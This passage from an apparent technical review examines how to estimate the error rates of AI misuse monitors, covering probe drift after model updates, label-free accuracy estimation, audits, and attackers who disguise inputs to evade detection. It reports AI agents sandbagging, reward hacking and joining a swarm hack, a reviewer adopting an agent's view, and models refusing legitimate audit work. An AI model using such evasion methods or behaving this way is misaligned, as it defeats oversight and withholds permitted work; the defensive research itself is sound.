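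The study tested a repair for damaged probes called realignment. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, which the old probe can use. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment fixed all of them. Duan counted a probe as fixed if it recovered at least half its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70. The personal-information monitor returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Retraining a probe on labelled examples from the new model also recovered nearly all of the loss, so the new activations still contained the information, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

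### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria, even though the false-positive rates of 11 had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. This is mainly because Duan judged probes by how well they rank prompts, while Shire and Kim judged them by their results at a fixed threshold. A shift in all the scores changes those results but not the ranking.

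Shire and Kim tested two ways of realigning the probe on their 18 cases and nine fine-tunes. The AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

This does not explain why the AUROC itself fell so much more in Duan's study. The median change after LoRA fine-tuning was −0.037, compared with −0.009 in Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes. Shire and Kim say they cannot separate the effects of the model, data, task and amount of training. The choice of token is one plausible cause. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token, the largest fall in AUROC among the Phase 2 updates grew from about 0.004 to 0.048,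 just short of a big drop. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that detect who wrote a text. Probes that read the text itself carried over to later versions of a model with little loss, and additional training changed the activations more at the position where the model forms its answer.

The choice of layer probably contributed as well. Duan averaged results over six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim found AUROC losses of up to 0.11.

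Different starting models may explain why some thresholds moved further than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes trained at successive stages of OLMo's development. The directions from the later stages were almost identical to each other, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. This fits Shire and Kim's results for OLMo 2, where the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold in the first stage of chat training and by about 5% in each of the next two.

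Probes that use relative representations might need less repair after a model update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference prompts. When the model changes, the developer runs the reference prompts through it again, so the angles may stay similar even if the activations do not. After fine-tuning and quantization similar to Duan's, these probes kept more of their AUROC than standard probes did. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so the developer would still need to check the threshold.

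The same caution applies to Duan's reassuring results on quantization. Shire and Kim's 16 updates did not include quantization, and Varshney points out that some quantization methods add constant offsets to activations, which could shift every score. A nearly unchanged AUROC after quantization is good evidence that the probe still ranks prompts correctly, but the developer should run the stored benign prompts through the quantized model before relying on the old false-positive rate.

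## Estimating error rates on live traffic with few or no labels

A developer can use stored prompts to measure how an update changes a monitor's scores, but live traffic contains other prompts, and their mix changes over time. On live traffic, the developer has millions of scores and almost no labels. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Each depends on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old, and none gives a useful estimate of how often a monitor misses rare harm.

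### Accuracy and agreement on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of image classifiers on familiar test data and on data from a new source, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras or satellite images from later years. They converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, which also straightens a binormal ROC curve, and plotted accuracy on the new source against accuracy on the familiar data. In many tests, the classifiers fell close to a straight line. A developer who knows the line can predict another classifier's accuracy on the new source from its accuracy on the familiar data.

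To draw the line, the developer needs labels from the new source to measure the accuracy of several classifiers there. The method also assumes that the shift affects all the classifiers in the same systematic way. Miller and colleagues found much weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from a new hospital. Across Google's 13 cyber-misuse probes, miss rates on short attacks were also only weakly related to miss rates on long ones.

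A line fitted to all the data can also hide a different trend in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images that break the pattern. They found groups, occasionally making up more than half of a test set, on which classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. Harmful exchanges are a tiny part of live traffic, so a monitor could do badly on them without noticeably changing a line fitted to all of it.

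In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the need for new labels by counting how often two neural networks gave the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Suppose one pair of classifiers agrees on 90% of old cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 88%. After conversion with Φ⁻¹, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.33. A classifier that is 93% accurate on the old data would then have a predicted accuracy of about 85% on the new data.

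This prediction is too optimistic if the classifiers make the same new mistakes. All five probes in *Latent Undertow* flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, the set of harmless conversations involving software tools. Any two of them therefore agreed on at least 94% of the conversations, nearly always by wrongly flagging them. Baek and colleagues also found that the pattern seemed to hold only for neural networks. Linear probes are particularly unsuitable. An averaging linear probe trained to convergence ends up with almost the same weights whatever its random start, so two versions will agree on nearly everything.

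### Average thresholded confidence

The method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) needs only one classifier and uses its confidence in each answer. If a probe calls a text harmful when its output is above 0.5, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 both mean a confidence of 0.9. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of stored examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new examples.

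For example, take ten stored texts, of which the probe classified eight correctly, and ten new texts without labels:

| | Confidence, from highest to lowest | Share above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored texts | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55 | 80% |
| New texts | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.79, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52 | 50% |

Eight of the ten stored texts are above a cut-off of 0.70, which matches the probe's 80% accuracy on them. Five of the new texts are above it, so the estimated accuracy on the new texts is 50%. The number of stored texts below the cut-off has to equal the number the probe got wrong, but they need not be the same texts.

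Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on many image datasets and some text, with shifts such as added noise and unfamiliar varieties of the same objects. Their method assumes that the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same, so that when a classifier makes more mistakes, its confidence also falls. A probe can break this assumption by being confidently wrong. Google's averaging linear probe missed 99% of long attacks because harmless code diluted the harmful requests. Its scores on those attacks were probably similar to its scores on the code alone, so this method would have given no warning.

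### Warning signs in the geometry of activations

Another approach is to check the activations for signs of likely failure before any new data arrive. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treated the activations for all the images of one class as a cloud of points and measured its shape in two ways. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud varies, with more weight given to the points that matter most for telling classes apart. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means the network has compressed the cloud in a way that does little to separate the classes.

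Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on ten classes of image, all reaching a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations to recognise unfamiliar classes. Networks with a low effective dimension and utility generally did worse on this new task, possibly because they rely on a few features specific to their training images, such as grass for recognising cows. Test accuracy on the original classes was a weak and inconsistent predictor of performance on the new ones.

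The team then examined 20 public network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights, the newer always having higher test accuracy. The published results list 14 pairs for which the two measures gave a clear result, with nine new tasks for each pair. Choosing by these measures identified the version that did better on the new task in 92 of the 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing by test accuracy was right 37% of the time, apparently across all 20 pairs, and would have been right about 32% of the time on the same 126 comparisons.

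However, the measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 pairs. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), so the measures did only slightly better than a rule that uses no geometry. Eight of the 14 pairs also came from one family of designs, and in one large network the measures were right on only one of nine tasks.

The new tasks also differed from monitoring because each came with labelled images for training a new classifier, whereas a monitor on live traffic keeps its old weights. Chou and colleagues' test on corrupted images of the original classes is closer to monitoring, because the original classifier ran unchanged. For the corrupted images, test accuracy was the best predictor, although it did not always work, and the link between the geometric measures and accuracy did not hold. Even for new classes, where the measures can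 help a developer choose between models, they do not give an error rate.

### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that, in general, estimating accuracy on new unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data. Without an assumption linking the old data to the new, no estimator works for every shift.

For example, suppose the invented service from the first section has 10 million exchanges and 10,058 alarms, and reviewers check every alarm and find 58 harmful exchanges. If the unflagged exchanges include 42 harmful ones, the monitor misses 42% of harm. If attackers have found a disguise and 900 more of the unflagged exchanges are harmful, it misses 942 out of 1,000, or 94%. The texts, activations and scores are the same in both cases, and only the correct labels of those 900 exchanges differ.

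Any estimator that uses only the stored data and the unlabelled traffic receives the same inputs in both cases, so it gives the same answer and must be wrong in at least one. More traffic or a more sophisticated method will not fix this. The developer needs either an assumption that rules out one of the cases or labels for some of the unflagged exchanges.

Whether an assumption is reasonable depends on the cause of the shift. If a service expands into a new country, harmful requests in the new language may produce somewhat lower scores and lower confidence, as these methods assume. But attackers look for texts that the monitor scores as harmless, which can violate that assumption. A method that learns from past shifts, such as Duan's predictor for model updates, has the same limitation when the next shift is of a different kind.

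### Why accuracy is the wrong target for rare harm

Even a very good estimate of accuracy would give almost no information about misses. On the invented service, 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor is 99.8996% accurate. With the same false-positive rate, it would be 99.899% accurate if it detected no harm and 99.9% accurate if it detected all of it, a difference of only 0.001 percentage points. An estimation error of 0.1 points would be excellent by the standards of this research, but it is 100 times as large as that difference.

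A developer could estimate misses by converting each score into a probability of harm and adding up the probabilities for the unflagged exchanges. This works only if the probabilities are accurate for exchanges that are extremely unlikely to be harmful. The invented service has about 10 million unflagged exchanges, so raising the average probability from 0.0004% to 0.0014% would raise the estimate from about 40 missed cases to about 140. Checking probabilities this small would require labels for hundreds of thousands of low-scoring exchanges.

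### What the flag rate shows

The share of exchanges that a monitor flags is easy to measure and needs no labels. Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Harmful exchanges that raise an alarm make up a share πD of all traffic, and benign ones that do so make up (1 − π)F. The flag rate is their sum:

q = πD + (1 − π)F

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

F = (q − πD) / (1 − π)

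Because the detection rate must be between 0 and 100%, we can bound the false positive rate, F. Suppose the monitor flags 0.12% of traffic and at most 0.01% is harmful. F is lowest when the base rate is 0.01% and the monitor detects everything, which gives (0.12% − 0.01%) / 0.9999, or 0.11%. If the monitor detects nothing, F is 0.12%. In a million exchanges, the monitor would raise 1,200 alarms, and at least 1,100 would be false.

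The same alarms provide no information about the detection rate, because the 1,200 could include all 100 harmful exchanges or none of them. The table shows what a flag rate of 0.12% implies for different limits on the base rate.

| Highest plausible base rate | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.119% to 0.12% | 0% to 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% to 0.12% | 0% to 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.07% to 0.12% | 0% to 100% |
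| 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.12% | 0% to 100% |

The upper limit on the base rate has to come from other evidence, such as past investigations. But the highest possible false-positive rate barely depends on that limit, so a developer who knows only that harm is rare can be confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than about 0.12%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.05% of production traffic. If the base rate was at most 0.01%, the false-positive rate was between 0.04% and 0.05%.

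A developer can measure the flag rate before the monitor affects anyone by running it on live traffic and recording its alarms without acting on them. If 1,200 of a million independent exchanges trigger alarms, the flag rate is 0.12%, with a margin of error of about 0.007 percentage points. The developer can also set the threshold at the score that 0.1% of live exchanges exceed. The false-positive rate will then be about 0.1% or lower, however unusual the service's traffic is. The same threshold could have a very different false-positive rate on stored data.

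Silent running has limits even for estimating the false-alarm rate. Exchanges from the same user are not independent, so the margin of error is wider than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. Traffic from a quiet week in August may not represent traffic at the start of the university term. Users can also change their behavior once the monitor starts blocking answers. If someone rewords an innocent request three times and the monitor blocks every version, one false alarm becomes four. And if the target flag rate is as low as the base rate of harmful exchanges, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from almost zero to the target, since the highest scores might all belong to harmful exchanges.

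The developer can manage these problems by running the monitor for longer, separating the results by type of customer and reading a sample of the alarms. Silent running is therefore a good way to forecast false alarms, but it is almost useless for forecasting misses, because reading the alarms shows how many are genuine but not how many harmful exchanges raised no alarm.

### Working backwards to the base rate

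Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) used the same relationship to estimate the mix of classes in new data, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. If D and F are known from stored data, the base rate is

π = (q − F) / (D − F)

Epidemiologists use this calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With more than two classes, it becomes a system of linear equations, which has one solution as long as the classifier responds differently to each class, even if it is inaccurate. Lipton and colleagues tested the method by changing the proportions of different digits or objects in image datasets.

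The method assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of harmful and benign texts change but the distribution within each group doesn't, so D and F stay the same. Live traffic usually violates this assumption because attackers write new kinds of harmful text and users bring new kinds of harmless text. These can change D and F, but the formula still converts every change in the flag rate into a change in the estimated share of harmful texts.

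When harm is rare, the calculation is also very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. Suppose stored tests gave a false-positive rate of 0.10% and a detection rate of 58%, and the monitor flags 0.12% of live traffic. The formula gives a base rate of about 345 harmful exchanges per million. If the false-positive rate is really 0.11%, the estimate falls by half, and at 0.12% it falls to zero. A stored test with 100,000 benign texts has a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points at this rate, so sampling error alone could account for the entire estimate.

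### Random audits of unflagged traffic

Estimating misses requires reviewing exchanges that raised no alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic, with activation probes followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red-teamers try to defeat the system.

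These checks complement one another. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks include only behaviour that somebody has noticed or imagined. An audit of current traffic can find other kinds of harm, provided the sample includes activity that the probes did not flag.

Suppose a monitor leaves a million exchanges unflagged, and the developer sends a random 5% of them, or 50,000, to reviewers, who find two harmful ones. Each audited exchange represents 20 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 40 missed cases. That estimate is imprecise because two is a small count. An audit could plausibly find two cases if audits of this size found anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 on average. Multiplying by 20 gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 144 missed cases.

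If the monitor's alarms included 58 genuine ones, the estimated detection rate is 58 out of 98, or 59%, with an interval from 29% to 92%. That interval is wide for an audit that would take nearly 1,700 hours at two minutes per exchange, but it does rule out the monitor missing almost everything, which unlabelled data could never do. Even if the audit found no harmful exchanges, up to about 60 missed cases would still be plausible.

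The estimate improves as audits accumulate. After 20 audits of this size covering 20 million unflagged exchanges, reviewers might have found 40 harmful ones. The interval would then be 29 to 54 missed cases per million, and with 58 genuine alarms per million, the detection rate would be between 52% and 67%. But this is an average over the whole period, so if attackers found a way around the monitor in the last week, it would reflect little of the change.

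A developer can also concentrate the audit on exchanges that are more likely to be harmful. For example, they could split the million unflagged exchanges into the 50,000 with the highest scores and the remaining 950,000, then audit 25,000 from each group. A harmful exchange found in the high-scoring group counts as 2 and one from the other group counts as 38, so the estimate of the total remains unbiased. The gain depends on where the missed cases are:

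| Share of the 40 missed cases in the high-scoring group | Standard error, split audit | Standard error, simple random audit |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | 11 | 28 |
| 30 of 40 | 20 | 28 |
| 10 of 40 | 33 | 28 |

The split audit works best when harmful exchanges score just below the monitor's threshold, and worst when an attack gives them ordinary scores. Developers most need to discover the second kind of failure. They would miss it if they audited only the high-scoring group, so they also have to audit some exchanges with low scores.

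### Errors by the reviewer

Few companies could pay people to read 50,000 exchanges regularly, and an AI reviewer makes mistakes of its own. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had the model that wrote a response also assess the conversation. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, along with the type of harm, whether it refused the request, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

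With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If it reviewed the 50,000 audited exchanges with the same false-positive rate, it would raise about 500 false alarms, which people could check in about 17 hours. If it also caught 78% of the harmful exchanges, two confirmed cases would suggest 2 / 0.78, or 2.6, harmful exchanges in the sample and 51 missed cases in the whole million, instead of 40.

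However, the figure of 78% measures agreement with another classifier. It would equal the detection rate only if the conversations that the classifier caught were as easy for self-assessment to detect as those it missed. An invented set of 1,000 harmful conversations shows how large the difference could be:

| | Plainly harmful (500) | Disguised (500) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 450 (90%) | 50 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
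| Flagged by self-assessment | 425 (85%) | 75 (15%) | 500 (50%) |
| Flagged by both, if independent within each type | 382.5 | 7.5 | 390 |

Self-assessment flags 390 of the classifier's 500 conversations, or 78%, but only half of all harmful ones. With a detection rate of 50%, two confirmed cases in the audit would imply 80 missed cases. The false-positive rate may be too high. If it was also calculated by treating the classifier's verdict as correct, it would count harmful conversations that only self-assessment caught as false positives. Such conversations probably exist, because Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

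Comparing reviewers with human labels avoids this problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several language models on records of AI agents from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour in these records. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. METR had produced most of the sandbagging by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instructions from its written reasoning.

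Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when it is important to catch nearly every case. Their conclusion about estimation holds when misbehaviour is common. Suppose 10% of 50,000 agent runs involve sandbagging. An auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 12.5% of the runs, and the base-rate formula would correctly give (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. If the false-positive rate were really 4% but the formula still used 5%, the auditor would flag 11.6% and the estimate would be 8.8%, which is still useful.

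If two of the 50,000 runs were harmful, the reviewer would flag about 2,500, nearly all of them harmless. If the actual false-positive rate were 4% instead of the assumed 5%, the formula would give a negative estimate for the share of harmful runs. When harm is rare, people therefore need to check the reviewer's alarms one by one instead of relying on the formula.

The reviewer's mistakes may also depend on what it is reading. Hall and Thompson quote METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that one of its AI reviewers, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript. A reviewer with this weakness would miss more cases when an agent plausibly justifies its actions, so its detection rate on crude misbehaviour would overstate how much subtle misbehaviour it catches. Self-assessment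 could have a similar weakness if a prompt that persuades the model to help also persuades it that the request was harmless.

Refusals can also bias an audit. Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review any of the records with METR's original prompt. A total refusal is easy to notice, but a reviewer that refused only the most harmful transcripts would be a greater problem, because dropping its refusals would remove the cases the audit was meant to find. The developer should have a person review the refused transcripts and not count them as harmless.

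The cost of review depends heavily on the length of each case. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis for its investigation, which covered the 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and a large collection of file fragments. A routine audit would be much less thorough, but the expense suggests that a developer could review a far smaller share of long agent runs than of short chats, so the intervals for missed harm would be wider for agent runs.

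### Guarantees from a labelled sample

A developer with some labelled cases can choose a threshold that limits either error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, applies a general method called risk control to monitors that check a model's output as it appears. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where a safety score falls below the threshold.

The method comes in two versions. One keeps the error rate within a limit on average, over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. To limit misses this way, the developer collects n harmful outputs and finds the strictest threshold (the one that raises the fewest alarms) for which

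(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here k is the number of harmful outputs in the calibration set that the monitor misses, and ε is the highest acceptable miss rate. If the set has 100 harmful outputs and ε is 10%, the monitor may miss at most 9 of them. At the same ε, the set needs at least 9 harmful outputs, and with exactly 9 the monitor may not miss any.

The other version keeps the error rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence, as Gao's order-statistic bound does for false alarms. This usually requires more data and a lower error rate on the calibration set.

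The team tested both versions on mathematical reasoning, where an unsafe output was a wrong answer, and on two collections of harmful exchanges. False alarms stayed within the limits. Detection depended on the quality of the scores. It was close to 100% on one collection, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples, but stayed below 80% on the other, which Llama Guard scored. On the mathematical problems, the team also kept the miss rate within set limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

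Another score, which took less compute, used the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, it detected around half of the wrong answers, compared with more than 90% for a separate scoring model. This shows that a monitor can have a valid guarantee on one error rate and still do very poorly on the other, although the score tested here was not an activation probe.

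Both versions assume that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. Independent random draws from the same traffic satisfy this condition. The experiments drew calibration and test cases from the same datasets, so they don't show that the guarantees hold when the data shifts. On AgentDojo, Gao's probe had a false-positive rate of 18.7%, against a limit of 10%, when the test used new tasks.

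For false alarms, a developer can keep the assumption roughly true by regularly recalibrating on recent traffic, nearly all of which is benign. For misses, the developer would need a recent random sample of harmful exchanges. At the audit example's rate of 98 harmful exchanges per million, a random sample of traffic would need about 92,000 exchanges to contain nine harmful ones, the minimum needed to limit the miss rate to 10% on average. A developer could get more examples from red-teaming or another company's incidents, but those would not be exchangeable with the attacks on the developer's own service. Even a perfectly drawn sample goes out of date when attackers change their methods in response to the monitor.

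## Attackers who respond to the monitor

An attacker can choose inputs to get past the monitor, so the scores of harmful texts depend partly on how attackers respond to it. A miss rate measured before release therefore describes only the attacks in the test. Most benign users ignore the monitor, so the scores of their texts don't change in response to it.

### The effect on each error rate

In the equal-spread model, a monitor detects a share Φ(d' − z) of harmful cases, where z is the threshold's distance above the benign mean. If attackers disguise their requests so that harmful scores fall by δ standard deviations, the detection rate falls to Φ(d' − δ − z). The false-positive rate stays at 1 − Φ(z). The table applies these formulas to the invented service's monitor.

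| Fall in harmful scores, in standard deviations | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC | False-positive rate needed to restore 58% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 58% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 21% | 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.82 | 14% |

The developer can't repair the monitor here by resetting the threshold on benign prompts, because the benign scores have not moved. That repair works when a model update raises or lowers all the scores together.

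Actual falls in detection can be much larger. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 that blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts adapted to get past the defences. The highest score among the 300 was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. Google's probe for Gemini failed less completely, missing 2.4% of published jailbreaks and 42% of rewritten attacks.

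The false-positive forecast still fails if the developer lowers the threshold to catch the new attacks (the last column shows the effect) or resets it using data that attackers can add to. Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that 1,000 of a million live exchanges exceed it, and 900 of those come from attackers. Only 100 benign exchanges then exceed the threshold, so the false-positive rate is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and detection of undisguised harm falls from 58% to 33%. Setting the threshold on stored prompts that outsiders cannot add to avoids this problem.

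### Adversarial and strategic classification

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalises this contest for spam filters as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier moves first, having learned from messages that nobody has tampered with. The adversary then alters malicious messages but cannot alter innocent ones, and each change carries a penalty. It looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets a message through, and makes them only if the gain exceeds that penalty. The classifier can then adjust to the altered messages. The game assumes that each side knows the other's penalties and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues call unlikely in practice, although they think rough guesses are plausible.

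The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could make up to 20 changes per message.

| Filter and messages | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the changes, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

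The ordinary filter's miss rate rose from 20% to 100% while its false positives stayed the same. The filter that anticipated the changes recovered all the lost detection, but it had exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. When the spammer could make a different kind of change, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the anticipating filter missed 164. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep responding to each other. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, so a measurement from one round was a poor predictor of the next.

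*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier and a player called Contestant responds. Contestant gains 2 points when a rejected input becomes accepted, so it changes the input whenever an acceptable version costs less than 2 points. In the idealised game, Jury knows these costs, the distribution of inputs and the correct labels. In the more realistic game, Jury knows only the costs and has to learn the rest from labelled examples. Contestant knows the classifier in both games.

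In Hardt and colleagues' model, the best classifier is the one that will be most accurate after people have responded to it, which may not be the most accurate one on existing data. Their example is a school that admits pupils according to how many books their parents own. The number of books predicts success at school, but parents who learn of the rule can buy books they never read. A probe that relies on the style of a request has the same weakness, because attackers can easily change the style. Wang and colleagues' probes seem to have relied on style, since they flagged most harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

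Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal classifier for some cost functions. Even approximating the best result is NP-hard for cost functions in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding classifiers that only need to be better than similar alternatives. A developer therefore can't count on being able to compute a monitor that accounts for every way attackers might respond.

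Honest users may also adapt to the monitor, for example by rewording a harmless request that it wrongly blocked. Blocking can therefore change the scores of benign requests too, although these users have much less reason than attackers to study the monitor.

### The price of a disguise

How far detection falls depends on what disguising a harmful input costs the attacker. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, put this cost into signal-detection terms. Their attacker minimises

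detection rate + λ × (distance between the altered and original messages)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ is the price of changing it. The attacker gains nothing by altering benign messages and leaves them alone. If the detector does not anticipate the attacker, the best strategy is to make every message that would raise an alarm less likely by the same factor. With D as the original detection rate, the new rate D' satisfies

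D' / (1 − D') = e^(−1/λ) × D / (1 − D)

A monitor that originally detected 58% of harmful messages would detect 34% at λ = 1, 16% at λ = 0.5 and less than 1% at λ = 0.2. The detection rate approaches zero as λ does. Hu and colleagues found that a detector designed to account for the attacker's response does better than this, but worse than it would with no attacker.

A developer can't learn λ from stored attacks, but can measure part of what an attacker loses by using a disguise, because a disguise that confuses the monitor may also confuse the model and worsen its answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two disguises suggested to them that attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy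 less.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that the monitor catches all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 92%.

Real tries are seldom independent. A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same text the same score every time, so 50 copies of one message amount to a single try. The 5% miss rate may also be an average over very different attackers. If half of them never get past the monitor and the other half have a 10% chance per try, a randomly chosen attacker has about a 50% chance of getting past it at least once in 50 tries. With an average miss rate of 5%, that chance can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how the tries are related.

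The attacker also gains nothing from a miss if the model refuses to help. If the model gives a useful answer in one in ten tries, independently of the monitor, the attacker's chance of success is 0.5% per try and 22% over 50 tries.

Banning accounts limits the number of tries. If the first alarm closes an account, an attacker with a 5% chance of evading the monitor on each try has only a 5% chance of evading it at all before losing the account. But innocent users also set off alarms. The table assumes independent exchanges and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

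| Account closed after | Attacker's chance of at least one miss first | Innocent users banned within 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm | 5% | 63% |
| 3 alarms | 14% | 8% |
| 5 alarms | 23% | 0.4% |

False alarms are likely to cluster among people such as security researchers, who would lose their accounts at a higher rate than the table shows. Bans also work only if new accounts are hard to get. If one alarm leads to a ban, an attacker with 14 accounts still has a 51% chance of getting at least one attempt past the monitor.

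Feedback from the monitor makes an attacker's later tries more likely to succeed. If the chance of a miss stays at 1%, at least one of ten tries will succeed about 10% of the time. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each try, that figure is about 43%. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* drops the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier and gives efficient algorithms for learning a linear classifier from its answers. Hiding a classifier's weights therefore gives limited protection if anyone can query it freely, although these algorithms do not carry over directly to a linear probe, since an attacker controls the text and not the activations.

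A developer can restrict feedback by sending alarms to reviewers without blocking the answer, but the attacker then receives the harmful answer. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attacker who gets no feedback from the deployed monitor and loses at the first alarm. This attacker's chance of success on each try does not improve with more tries. Withholding feedback protects much less if the monitor is publicly available, because attackers can test inputs on their own copy without the developer seeing the failures. Hardt and colleagues likewise argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, since information about a classifier can leak.

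### From small tests to large numbers of queries

Even without feedback, a large number of queries can expose failures that a small test missed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's output will show the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

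1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 0.002%, the chance is 86%, although no single query is dangerous by itself.

The most dangerous queries are often too rare to appear in the test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities they observe. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to −2.25 and then −1.69, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

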